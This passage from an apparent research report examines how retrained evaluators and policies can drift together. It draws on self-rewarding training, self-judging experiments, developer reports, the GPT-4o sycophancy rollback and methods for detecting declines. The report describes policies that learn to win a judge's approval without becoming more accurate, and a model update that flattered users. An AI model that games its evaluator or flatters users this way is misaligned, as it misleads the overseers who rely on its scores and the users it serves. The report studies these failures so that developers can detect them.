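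An early evaluator would detect some of these failures but not others. If the majority was wrong from the start, the final policy would also score well against π_0's votes, because most of them were for the same wrong answer. The model that always answers 0 is closer to shared shift. If π_0 would rarely have answered 0, the final policy's answers would score badly against π_0's votes, even though the latest votes all match them.

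The questions can change as well as the labels. In self-play systems such as R-Zero, which *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses as a baseline, a *challenger* model writes questions and a *solver* answers them. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) formalizes this kind of loop. The solver's combined answers label the new questions, the solver trains on those labels, and the updated solver labels the next round's questions. Agreement rates from different rounds are hard to compare because harder questions lower agreement even if the solver has improved.

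*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* adds some outside information to R-Zero. It gives the challenger human-written examples and trains the solver on a mixture of human and generated questions of medium difficulty. Such questions are useful for learning, but the solver's answers to them vary between attempts, so we expect the majority answer to be wrong more often than on easy questions.

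*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys other safeguards, including a slowly updated teacher model and a check for whether correct answers are disappearing from the votes. It concludes that these safeguards reduce the tendency to reinforce the model's existing beliefs, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### What the guarantees for self-rewarding training cover

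Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model. In their version, the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current policy:

r_t(y | x) = log π_t(y | x).

Each round maximises this reward minus a penalty for moving away from π_t. The exact solution raises every answer's probability to the same power, greater than one, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose there are two answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the power is 2. Over three rounds, the leading answer's probability rises to 69%, 84% and 96%. Accuracy rises with it if that answer is correct, but if it is wrong, accuracy falls from 40% to 31%, 16% and 4%, even though every new policy passes a per-round test that uses the current reward.

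The theorem covers both cases because it concerns only the model's confidence. Let y*_T be the answer that the final policy considers most likely. With high probability, the share of prompts on which π_T gives y*_T a probability of 1−δ or less is at most, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here n is the number of answer pairs per round, T is the number of rounds and κ_0 is the average of 1 divided by the probability of π_0's most likely answer. κ_0 is large when π_0 gives even its most likely answer a low probability, but the term containing κ_0 shrinks exponentially as T grows. The bound does not include the true objective J. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as making the model internally consistent, not as fitting an external preference.

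The theorem also assumes that the class of models contains the exact solution to each round's optimisation. In every round, not just the first, the most likely answer on every prompt must have a probability of at least c and lead the runner-up by at least γ in log-probability.

For long answers, c is tiny. If the starting model gives its most likely answer a probability of 90% at each of 200 steps, the complete answer has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so 1/√c is about 38,000. If γδ is at most 1, and ignoring hidden constants, each round needs more than a billion pairs to bring the bound below 1. The result is more informative for short answers.

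The theorem also uses a probability as the reward, not a written judgement, so it doesn't directly cover the self-rewarding models in the AlpacaEval experiments. The theorem would support a claim about J if a developer had outside evidence that the model's most likely answers were usually correct.

### Wrong answers that convince the judge

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured both approval and correctness in a self-judging loop. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school maths problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou made the model answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, so that it would make plenty of errors.

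Over three random seeds, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to an average of 93.8%, while the share that matched the correct solution went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, approval stayed near 90% and accuracy roughly flat. The policy didn't become noticeably worse at maths, but a developer who relied on the judge would have seen a 22-point improvement when accuracy hadn't improved.

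The same model writes and judges the answers, but the paper doesn't specify whether later rounds judge with the updated weights. A separate test suggests that approval could rise without any change in the judge. When Zhou froze the original judge, it accepted 65% of the original policy's wrong answers and 89% of the trained policy's. This is evidence that a policy can learn to exploit a judge's existing errors, but not clear evidence of shared shift. Comparing the first and last policies with the original judge would not have exposed the problem.

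Some other judges would not have exposed it either. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 48% to 57% with a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% with a Gemma judge and from 57% to 77% with a larger Qwen model. Requiring three judges from different model families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers in one run, and an average of 65% over three runs. When Zhou trained the policy against such a panel, the share of wrong answers that all its judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

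The effect varies with the random seed and the policy's accuracy. Zhou repeated the loop with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and five seeds. In three runs, approval rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed about the same. In the other two, approval fell by 5.5 and 1.2 points, and accepted errors did not increase. Approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so a more accurate policy leaves less room for a gap. When the Qwen model could reason before answering and started at 84% accuracy, the final gap was only 9 points.

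When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to solve the problem as part of its evaluation. Basing the training reward on independent solutions prevented the inflation, but accuracy still did not improve.

This worked because the judge was allowed to reason, which let it solve 93% of the problems, while the policy was not allowed to reason. On programming tasks, the same procedure made the results slightly worse when the judge was a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

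### One set of parameters for two jobs

When one model both writes programs and judges them, training it for one job can change how it does the other. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, studied this by training a small set of weights added to a 3-billion-parameter programming model, about 1% of the total. One version learned only from the results of running its programs. The other also learned to choose the better of two programs and to repair failed ones. All of its training updated the same added weights.

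In the second version, the training pass rate rose from 0.593 after the first round to 0.696 after the sixth, while the score on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 programming problems, fell from 0.799 to 0.774. The original model had scored 0.796, and the version that learned only from running programs was still at that score in round 5. By then, the second version's KL divergence from the original model was about 34 times as large as the other version's. The average length of the solutions used in training fell from 185 tokens to 86 by the sixth round.

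The reward in both versions came from unit tests, so it did not drift as the model changed. The experiment instead shows drift in a policy whose parameters serve several purposes. Repair was also weighted twenty times as heavily as comparing programs, so the results are better evidence about learning to repair than about learning to judge.

The fall on HumanEval is about four problems in a single run with one seed, which Batjargal and Tomuro consider too small to be significant. They put more weight on the divergence and the shorter solutions. But the second version also received extra training updates, which could account for some of these differences, and they did not run a comparison with equal numbers of updates.

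A self-rewarding loop adds the opposite risk, that the judge may not improve. Training improves the model's answers but usually doesn't directly teach it to judge, which Zhou and colleagues suggest is one reason their judges failed to improve. If the judge had separate parameters, a developer could update or freeze it independently, but it could still learn from bad labels.

### Criteria that change meaning

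A rubric may seem more stable than a model's opinion because anyone can read it. But in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), *semantic drift* means a change in what a criterion means during training even though its wording stays the same. The survey gives three causes:

- The policy's answers change, so "factual accuracy" has to separate small errors where it once separated good answers from bad ones.
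- The policy learns to satisfy the wording without the intention, for example by stating that it has checked its answer.
- The model that applies the rubric changes, and the same words produce different scores.

Only the third cause changes the evaluator. The first two can occur with a frozen evaluator, whose errors can differ from one policy to the next.

The rubric's text can also change. Shan and Shao describe a system, EvoLM, in which a vague instruction to ensure mathematical accuracy became a check that the answer is 144. This makes judging easier and more consistent, but if 144 came from a mistake by the policy, the new rubric would reject correct answers.

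To measure drift, the survey proposes scoring a fixed set of answers in each round and subtracting the correlation between the current and original scores from 1. With a frozen, deterministic judge and an unchanged rubric, the result is always zero, so the measure can't detect the first two causes. A high value also doesn't show whether the new scores are worse. Shan and Shao state that the measure has yet to be validated empirically, and they classify semantic drift as a synthesis of existing literature, not an established finding. Semantic drift is a plausible route to shared shift, but it has much less evidence behind it than length bias or majority-vote collapse.

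### Where joint training helped

*J-Zero* (2026) retrains its judge in each round of self-play, arguing that a fixed reward model may limit how far the system can improve.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* provides some of the best evidence in favour of this approach. It starts with an 8-billion-parameter policy and an existing reward model. After the policy trains on the reward model's rankings, the reward model is trained to prefer the new policy's answers to the old policy's. This assumes that the update improved the policy. If the new policy is worse, most of the labels will train the reward model to prefer worse answers.

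Two checks reduce this risk. The new policy must win at least 60% of comparisons with the old one on 2,000 fixed prompts, and training discards pairs in which the new answer scores much lower than the old one. But both checks use the reward model that the policy has just trained against, so they can't catch that model's errors.

The method worked well on outside benchmarks. The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after one update and 54.1% after two, while three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%. On a harder set of technical questions, the final scores were 38.4% for the method and 34.7% for DPO with the fixed reward model. The reward model's accuracy on labelled pairs also rose, from 84.7% to 87.0%, almost entirely because of a 9.3-point gain on reasoning. The final reward model was also better than the original at training a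 different policy.

The initial reward model was already strong and the main run had only two policy updates, so the assumption that newer answers are better was probably true most of the time. Training the reward model only on comparisons between new and old policies slightly reduced its accuracy. *Mutual-Taught* therefore mixed in preference data labelled by the original reward model, and restarted the reward model from its original weights at each update. A second pass through the data brought further gains, but *Mutual-Taught* warns that overoptimisation may occur if the rounds continue indefinitely.

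*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) revises prompts instead of model weights. One agent, the *solver*, carries out tasks such as editing spreadsheets, and another, the *grader*, scores the results. An updating agent rewrites the grader's prompt in odd-numbered rounds and the solver's in even-numbered ones. It receives no reference answers, but it can examine the files the solver produced and search the web for good practice.

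| Benchmark | Solver at start | Best fixed-grader method | Solver after DUET | Grader agreement with reference, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 92.8 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 67.9% → 75.0% |
| Customer service | 80.3 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 88.7% → 89.3% |
| Professional work with spreadsheets | 47.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 68.4% → 78.5% |
| Spreadsheet editing | 72.6 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 71.9% → 72.8% |

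The solver improved on all four benchmarks. The grader also agreed more often with the benchmarks' own evaluators, although two of its gains were smaller than the variation between runs. On the financial questions, revising the grader while the solver stayed fixed raised agreement only to 68.8%, which supports the idea that an evaluator learns from a policy's new mistakes.

DUET's default version used a labelled validation set to choose the best prompts and decide when to stop. The results were similar when it ran for a fixed number of rounds without this selection, so the labels don't explain the improvement. But the grader could run code or inspect files on most tasks, which gave it evidence beyond the solver's own account of its work.

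The comparison with other methods may also overstate the benefit of revising the evaluator, because DUET differs from them in how it selects tasks and revises prompts. When DUET's solver trained with each benchmark's fixed reference evaluator, it scored 96.0, 86.1, 54.9 and 84.7 on the four benchmarks. Revising the evaluator led to a higher score on customer service, a lower one on professional spreadsheet work, and little or no difference on the other two. Training the solver and evaluator together therefore roughly matched training with a good fixed evaluator, without needing one at the start.

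## What have developers who retrain their evaluators reported?

Companies that build chat models have been retraining their evaluators since at least 2022, usually with larger models and many more human labels than the experiments described so far. Their reports are less controlled than experiments, and each company chooses what to publish. But they show which comparisons developers make between rounds.

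### Anthropic's weekly updates

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a 52-billion-parameter assistant that the AI company Anthropic retrained roughly once a week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with recent policies and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers added these choices to the earlier ones, trained a new reward model on the combined data and trained a new policy against it. They started a new training run each time instead of continuing from the last policy. In the later simulations by Wolf and colleagues, pooling labels and restarting the policy worked best.

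The researchers often gave crowdworkers several policies at once, from different weeks and different points in training, to keep the answers varied and allow direct comparisons. They converted the workers' choices into Elo scores, where the gap between two policies' scores gives the chance that workers prefer one to the other. They measured these scores relative to the starting model, π_0, so people rather than a reward model judged how far the policies had moved from it.

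The crowdworkers clearly preferred the final policies to both the starting model and policies trained without the weekly data. This is the best evidence in the developers' reports discussed here that a loop with a retrained evaluator can end with a policy people prefer to the first one.

A lead of one point under the reward model should be worth about 174 Elo points. The policies improved considerably during training, but their Elo scores, based on the workers' choices, did not match these predictions. Bai and colleagues treat this as a failure of the reward model at high scores, and attribute a significant part of it to answers that differed from its training data. If we take the workers' preferences as J, the mismatch measures the error change on a real system.

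The final reward model was also less accurate on better answers. It predicted the workers' choices 74% of the time on data collected mostly with the starting model, 70% on answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% on data from the weekly rounds.

Bai and colleagues tested whether fresh labels helped even when there were no more of them. They trained two policies with identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage of data collection, and the other used the same number, drawn equally from the first stage, the best-of-several stage and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy, which supports the case for retraining on newer answers.

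The workers' approval is an imperfect measure of the true objective. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of comparisons. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to check many facts, and found that workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. A policy that learned to invent plausible links could therefore have raised both its reward model score and its Elo score.

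The workers' standards may also have changed. The Elo gaps between some models were smaller than in an earlier study. Bai and colleagues mainly attribute this to a change in how they sampled answers, but also suggest that workers used to better policies may have had different expectations. Asking the same people to compare two policies side by side reduces this problem, because any change in their standards applies to both.

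### Five versions of Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained the chat versions of its open language models. Meta collected labels in weekly batches, eventually reaching 1.4 million comparisons. As the labels accumulated, it retrained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and produced five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before each new round of training, it collected labels on answers from the latest policy.

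Meta used several comparisons to follow progress:

| Purpose | Judge | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a policy within a round | The latest reward models | Other candidates from that round |
| Checking the reward models | A more general reward model | The latest reward models' scores |
| Checking for a decline | Labellers in the next round | The new policy against the previous one |
| Following progress across versions | Meta's reward models and GPT-4 | Each version against ChatGPT |
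| Testing major versions | Human raters | Other developers' models |

The more general reward model was trained on a variety of public preference datasets. Meta used it to make sure its own reward models' scores did not drift away from human preferences. *Llama 2* reports that Meta observed no such divergence, and suggests that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it.

This check could detect a shift shared by Meta's labellers and its reward models. If the labellers had rewarded agreeableness more strongly in each batch, the reward models would have learned to do the same, but a fixed model trained on other people's labels would not, and the two sets of scores would have diverged. However, the paper describes the result without giving the scores, and does not specify whether the general model stayed the same throughout. Meta's reward models were also trained partly on public datasets,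 so they and the general model could have made the same mistakes.

Comparing each policy with its predecessor has a different weakness, because small losses are hard to detect. If each new policy won only 49% of comparisons with the one before, detecting this reliably would take about 20,000 comparisons in every round. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the last policy after ten such steps would win only 40% of comparisons with the first, and about 200 comparisons between those two would reveal the decline. *Llama 2* describes this check without reporting its results.

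Reward models are also least accurate when the answers being compared are similar, as answers from neighbouring policies often are. On Meta's helpfulness data, the helpfulness reward model agreed with labellers on 80.7% of pairs where they called one answer significantly better. It agreed on 54.7%, little better than chance, where they called the difference negligible or were unsure.

The comparisons with ChatGPT are more informative about the whole run, because one judge can compare every version with the same opponent. When Meta's reward models were the judge, its policies overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after RLHF-V3. Their lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Human raters put the largest model roughly level with ChatGPT on helpfulness, with 36% wins, 31.5% ties and 32.5% losses. The prompts differed,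 so these percentages are not strictly comparable, but Meta's policies did less well with judges outside its training loop.

Meta did find one decline, in RLHF-V3, which was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines even though the policies were improving overall. Researchers noticed this by reading the model's poems. Until then, Meta had trained each version only on the best answers from the version before. It then added the best answers from all earlier versions, which fixed the problem.

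*Llama 2* treats the decline in rhyming as *forgetting*, the loss of an ability that newer training data no longer cover. There is no evidence that a change in the reward model caused or hid the decline.

### Kimi K2's critic

Many developers now use judge models alongside or instead of reward models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. For open-ended requests, K2 compared pairs of its own answers using a set of rubrics. Moonshot calls the model in this role the *critic*.

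Like the self-rewarding models in the previous section, K2 was both policy and evaluator, but its critic also learned from outside information. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained the critic on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 also attempted tasks whose answers a program could check, such as maths and programming problems, and Moonshot continually updated the critic with the results so that its standards would keep up with the policy.

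Verified answers can correct a critic that has begun to approve of whatever the policy writes, because on some tasks they will show that the approval was wrong. The correction may not carry over to other tasks. For example, a critic could become very good at spotting wrong proofs and still prefer advice that flatters the user.

Moonshot's rubrics forbid replies that open by complimenting the user or the question, and replies in which the model explains why its own answer is good. But Moonshot warns that the rubrics may favour confident answers even to ambiguous questions, because they discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong". Verifying more maths answers wouldn't remove this bias if the rubrics stayed the same.

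Moonshot updated the critic continually, so there were no separate rounds after which it would naturally have saved an old version. It describes how the updates worked but doesn't compare early and late critics. The outside tests of K2 included blind votes by users on a public leaderboard, where it ranked fifth overall in July 2025. Those votes compared the finished model with other companies' models, so they don't measure how K2 changed during training.

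Moonshot extended the approach in K2's successor, K2.5. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), it used model-based evaluators for chat, coding, search and other tasks, in addition to rewards from verified results. It used several alternative rubrics to make it harder for the policy to exploit any one of them. The report describes the qualities these evaluators reward, such as helpfulness and the right level of detail, but not how often Moonshot renewed the evaluators or whether it kept older versions. Moonshot did use K2 to check K2.5's answers to some visual puzzles, so an earlier release can evaluate a later one.

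*Reward Engine* (2026), a research system, has a more explicit procedure for changing an evaluator. It tests the reward against counterexamples before use and, if the reward needs repair, checks the repaired version on all the cases collected so far. It then freezes the reward while agents use it. The checks can stop a new evaluator from repeating a known mistake, but they don't protect against mistakes that nobody has recorded. Meta similarly set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch of labels to test its reward models.

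### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and the user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes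 favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, the new version did well on most of OpenAI's offline tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

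OpenAI gave user approval more influence over training, and the policy became more agreeable. The case is relevant mainly because the evaluator and the policy changed together. This resembles a single round of the earlier agreeableness example.

The user trial was a poor check on this change because OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people tend to approve of flattery, it raises both the training reward and the result of the trial. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The expert testers were asking whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, which may be why they noticed a problem that did not show up in the other measures.

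Scoring both versions with the old mix of reward signals might have revealed the change, since that mix had been limiting flattery. OpenAI doesn't mention such a comparison in its account, but it commits to testing for flattery before future releases and to blocking a release based on testers' judgements even when the numbers look good.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024 but published no measurements of flattery across them, so outsiders can't tell whether the problem had been growing or appeared all at once. The incident therefore doesn't show a decline over many rounds. The account also doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the new reward signal.

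### What developers would have to publish

None of the documents discussed here shows a policy getting worse over several rounds while successive evaluators approved each step. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because most of the published comparisons could not have revealed it. Anthropic's comparison with the starting model could have revealed a decline by crowdworkers' standards, but it showed an improvement. Meta's comparisons with ChatGPT could also have revealed an overall decline, unless the judges' errors hid it.

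To start with, outsiders would need the average scores that the first and last evaluators each gave to both the first and last policies on the same prompts. These scores could expose accumulated error, and disagreement between the two evaluators could be a sign of shared shift. Developers who keep their old models could produce these four averages with little effort.

To tell a correction from a new error when the evaluators disagree, outsiders would also need to know what had changed between rounds, including the instructions to labellers, the rubrics and the weights of different reward signals. OpenAI's account of the April update is unusually helpful because it identifies the new signal and its likely effect, although it gives no weights.

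Evaluators can also agree on a wrong judgment, so developers would need to publish direct comparisons of the first and last policies, made by people who could check the answers. The results should state how many comparisons people made, how much time they had and whether they could look things up. Separate results for each ability would also help, because Llama 2's trouble with rhyme would not have shown up in an overall average.

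Finally, developers would have to disclose how many candidates they trained in each round and how they chose between them. The evaluator's errors are more likely to have inflated a policy's score if it was the highest-scoring of twenty candidates than if it was the only one.

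## How can a decline that no round's evaluator reported be found?

A developer who has kept every policy and evaluator can make the comparisons that the per-round tests left out. This takes no new labels or further training, because any saved evaluator can score answers from any saved policy.

### Every policy under every evaluator

The comparison has four steps:

1. Choose prompts that played no part in training, and have every policy from π_0 to π_K answer them.
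2. Score all the answers with every evaluator from S_1 to S_K.
3. Enter the average scores in a table with one row per evaluator and one column per policy.
4. In each row, subtract π_0's average from every entry.

The subtraction is necessary because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Afterwards π_0 scores zero in every row, and each entry measures how much better or worse than π_0 an evaluator rates a policy:

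T_j(π_k) = S_j(π_k) − S_j(π_0).

The size of a point can still differ between rows. Dividing each row by the spread of that evaluator's scores on π_0's answers helps, but the sign of an entry is meaningful without this step. For a judge that only picks winners, the developer can enter each policy's win rate against π_0, treating 50% as zero.

The table below covers the first three rounds of the accumulated-error and agreeableness examples, in hundredths of a point. In the first run, each evaluator is assumed to be exact on the policies it did not test.

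| Run | Evaluator | π_0 | π_1 | π_2 | π_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated error | S_1 | 0 | +1 | −4 | −7 |
| | S_2 | 0 | −5 | −4 | −9 |
| | S_3 | 0 | −3 | −8 | −7 |
| Shared shift | S_1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| | S_2 | 0 | +1.5 | +2 | +1.5 |
| | S_3 | 0 | +2.5 | +4 | +4.5 |

The per-round tests use only two neighbouring entries in each row: π_0 and π_1 under S_1, π_1 and π_2 under S_2, and π_2 and π_3 under S_3. The newer policy scores higher in all six of these pairs. The last column compares the final policy, π_3, with π_0. With accumulated error, every entry in that column is negative, so this comparison would have shown the decline under any one of the evaluators. With shared shift, the first evaluator rates π_3 below π_0, but the later two rate it higher.

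It is also useful to look at what happens to a policy's score when a new evaluator takes over. In the first run, π_1 drops from +1 under S_1 to −5 under S_2. In the second, it rises from +0.5 to +1.5. These jumps explain why the tests and the last column can disagree:

T_K(π_K) = (sum of the margins) + (sum of the jumps),

where the jump after round k is T_{k+1}(π_k) − T_k(π_k). In the first run the margins add up to 3 and the jumps to −10, which gives −7. In the second the margins add up to 1.5 and the jumps to 3, which gives 4.5.

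A developer can track the jumps during a run by scoring π_0 and the latest policy with each new evaluator. Repeated drops mean each retraining removes some of the gain the previous evaluator recorded. This is expected when retraining corrects inflated scores, and it is a problem only if the drops outweigh the margins. Repeated rises could come from shared shift or from evaluators getting better at detecting real improvements.

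### Measuring progress when the opponents change too

Researchers in competitive coevolution faced this problem in the 1990s. They evolve two populations against each other, such as robot predators and robot prey, and score each individual against its current opponents. If the predators catch half the prey in every generation, both populations may be improving, or neither may be. In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed testing current individuals against the best opponents of earlier generations.

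In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) extended this to a *master tournament*, in which the best individual of each generation meets the best opponent of every generation. They ran ten simulations of 100 generations each. The predators could see the prey from a distance, but the prey could move twice as fast.

If both populations had improved steadily, predators would have caught all the prey from earlier generations, and prey would have escaped all the earlier predators. In a typical run, the robots did about as well against older opponents as against newer ones, and average performance over the ten runs did not rise. The robots sometimes found good strategies but lost them because a different strategy worked better against their current opponents. Both populations kept returning to strategies they had abandoned.

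The same method of measurement can be used on training loops, with policies in place of predators and evaluators in place of prey. The predator-prey results don't tell us how often training loops cycle, though, because prey evolve to defeat predators, whereas developers train a reward model to agree with labels.

Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, separates three kinds of progress that researchers had often confused:

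| Progress | In coevolution | Nearest equivalent in a training loop |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Better results against current opponents | A higher score under the current evaluator |
| Historical | Better results against earlier opponents | A higher score under earlier evaluators |
| Global | Better results against all possible opponents | A higher value on the true objective |

The last equivalence is loose, since a good policy does not have to score well under every possible evaluator. But Miconi's warning still applies. Treating historical progress as global progress amounts to using the training set as a test set, because the individuals evolved against the same opponents now used to test them. Each saved evaluator in a training loop likewise helped shape the policies it would now score.

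In one of Nolfi and Floreano's experiments, robots evolved against the champions of all previous generations. Miconi and Channon point out in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* that these robots became better at beating their ancestors' opponents, yet in some circumstances lost to robots that had evolved without the extra tests. Likewise, if a developer selects policies by their scores under old evaluators, those scores stop being independent evidence of quality.

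Tests that play no part in selection are more informative. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) recommends testing against opponents from a separate run of the same experiment. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) used this method on the best robots from 40 runs. One predator did well against most prey, but a prey from another run could make it spin harmlessly on the spot by moving back and forth.

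For a training loop, the equivalent is a second series of evaluators from a run with different labellers and a different starting model. If both series rate the last policy above the first, the result is less likely to be an accident of one run. The second series gives little protection against mistakes that both groups of labellers make.

A developer who lacks the compute for the full table can fill in part of it. Miconi and Channon tested only every tenth generation, which reduced the number of entries a hundredfold. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, compare only the newest and oldest candidates in memory, under every stored test. With ten evaluators, this takes 20 average scores instead of 110. They also found that the result can depend heavily on how far back the memory goes, so a developer who deletes old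 policies to save space should keep π_0.

### What the table cannot settle

An error that all the evaluators share does not show up in the table. If labellers in every round reward invented web links, every evaluator will learn to reward them, and every row will show an improvement as the links become more common. Positive entries throughout the table are therefore weaker evidence than they look, especially if all the evaluators were trained from the same base model on the same pool of labels.

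When the evaluators disagree, the older one may be unreliable because it was not trained on answers like the new policy's. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, a developer who trusted the first reward model over the later ones would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Labels from later rounds can help. Suppose S_1 matches the labellers' choices on 70% of the pairs from round 1 but only 55% of the pairs from round 10. Either it can't judge the new answers or the labellers' standards have changed. The developer can find out which by having the current labellers judge round-1 pairs. S_1 was trained on answers like these, so unfamiliarity cannot explain a disagreement. If the current labellers often reverse the original choices, the standards have probably changed. If they mostly confirm them, S_1 is more likely to be failing on the new answers.

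A confirmed change in the evaluator's standards could still be an improvement. To find out whether it is, the developer has to go back to the answers and have them judged by a source outside the retraining loop.

### Asking people to compare the first and last policies

The most direct check is to have people choose between answers from π_0 and π_K to the same new prompts. The answers should appear in random order, without saying which policy produced them, and people need enough time and information to find mistakes. The comparison is never perfectly blind, since regular users may recognise the newer policy's style.

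How many comparisons does this take? When two policies are close, the result of a single comparison has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the win rate over n independent comparisons has a standard error of 0.5/√n. At the usual 5% significance level, a difference from 50% counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. For a true win rate of 52%,

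0.02 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so √n = 70 and n = 4,900.

The same formula gives the numbers for other win rates:

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 51% or 49% | 19,600 |
| 52% or 48% | 4,900 |
| 55% or 45% | about 780 |
| 60% or 40% | about 200 |

Halving the difference between two policies quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. If each new policy wins only 48% of comparisons with its predecessor, then under the Bradley–Terry model the policy after ten rounds wins about 31% of comparisons with the first. Detecting this overall decline takes about 55 comparisons between the first and last policies, while detecting the decline in a single round takes 4,900.

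With 200 comparisons per round, the developer has only about an 8% chance of finding a statistically significant decline in any one round. Pooling all 2,000 comparisons between neighbouring policies gives only a 43% chance of detecting the decline. But 200 comparisons between the first and last policies would almost certainly reveal it.

These figures assume that the comparisons are independent. Ten people's verdicts on the same pair of answers provide less information than ten verdicts on different prompts, so a developer with a limited budget should usually add prompts first. The 31% figure also assumes that losses add up as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If preferences are circular, the last policy might lose to its predecessor and still beat π_0, which is another reason to compare the last policy directly with π_0.

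A good overall win rate can hide a serious loss on one kind of task. Checking each of ten abilities for a five-point difference would take about 7,800 comparisons in total, and more if the developer allows for the chance of a false alarm in one of the ten. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which losses would matter most.

### Judges that played no part in training

A judge model can make thousands of comparisons cheaply, and it serves as an outside check if the developer has never used it to train, to choose between candidates or to decide when to stop. It makes two kinds of errors.

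Random errors only make a difference harder to detect. If a judge agrees with careful people 80% of the time, whichever policy they prefer, a true win rate of 48% appears as 48.8%. The developer then needs about 13,600 comparisons instead of 4,900, which may be feasible.

More comparisons don't reduce a judge's consistent errors, such as overrating long or confident answers. Judges from other model families can share these errors, as in Zhou's self-judging experiments. The developer should first test the judge on a sample of both policies' answers that people have checked carefully, and look for mistakes that favour one policy.

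### Tasks with known answers

Some answers can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a maths answer matches a known solution. The coevolution literature has a similar idea. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) describes an experiment in which evolving poker players also faced hand-written strategies that never changed. These strategies were not especially good, but they gave the researchers a fixed standard for measuring progress.

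When both policies attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that exactly one of them solves affect the difference in accuracy. If such tasks make up a share d of the set, detecting a fall of size f takes about

n = 7.84 × d / f²

tasks, where 7.84 is the square of 2.8. With d = 10%, detecting a two-point fall takes about 2,000 tasks. A set of 164 programming problems, the size of HumanEval, could reliably detect a fall of about seven points. A stable score on a small benchmark is thus consistent with a real decline.

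The tasks must also stay out of the training data. And they cover only part of what most developers want.

### Occasional tests with a larger budget

Every evaluator works within limits, such as the time allowed for running a program or the minutes a labeller spends on an answer. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping these limits tight in each round for speed and occasionally testing with looser ones. In their example of a gate with a time limit, the decline becomes obvious once the limit is long enough for the slow solutions to finish.

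For a language model, a larger budget might mean longer conversations, access to the original sources, or an hour of an expert's time instead of three minutes. The increase has to be large enough to matter, since doubling a one-minute limit reveals nothing about solutions that take three minutes.

Each of these tests should compare the latest policy with π_0. If a test only compares it with the policy from the previous large test, small losses between tests can accumulate just as losses between rounds do. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast a decline could grow if the process that proposes updates adapts to the testing schedule.

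### What drift measures detect

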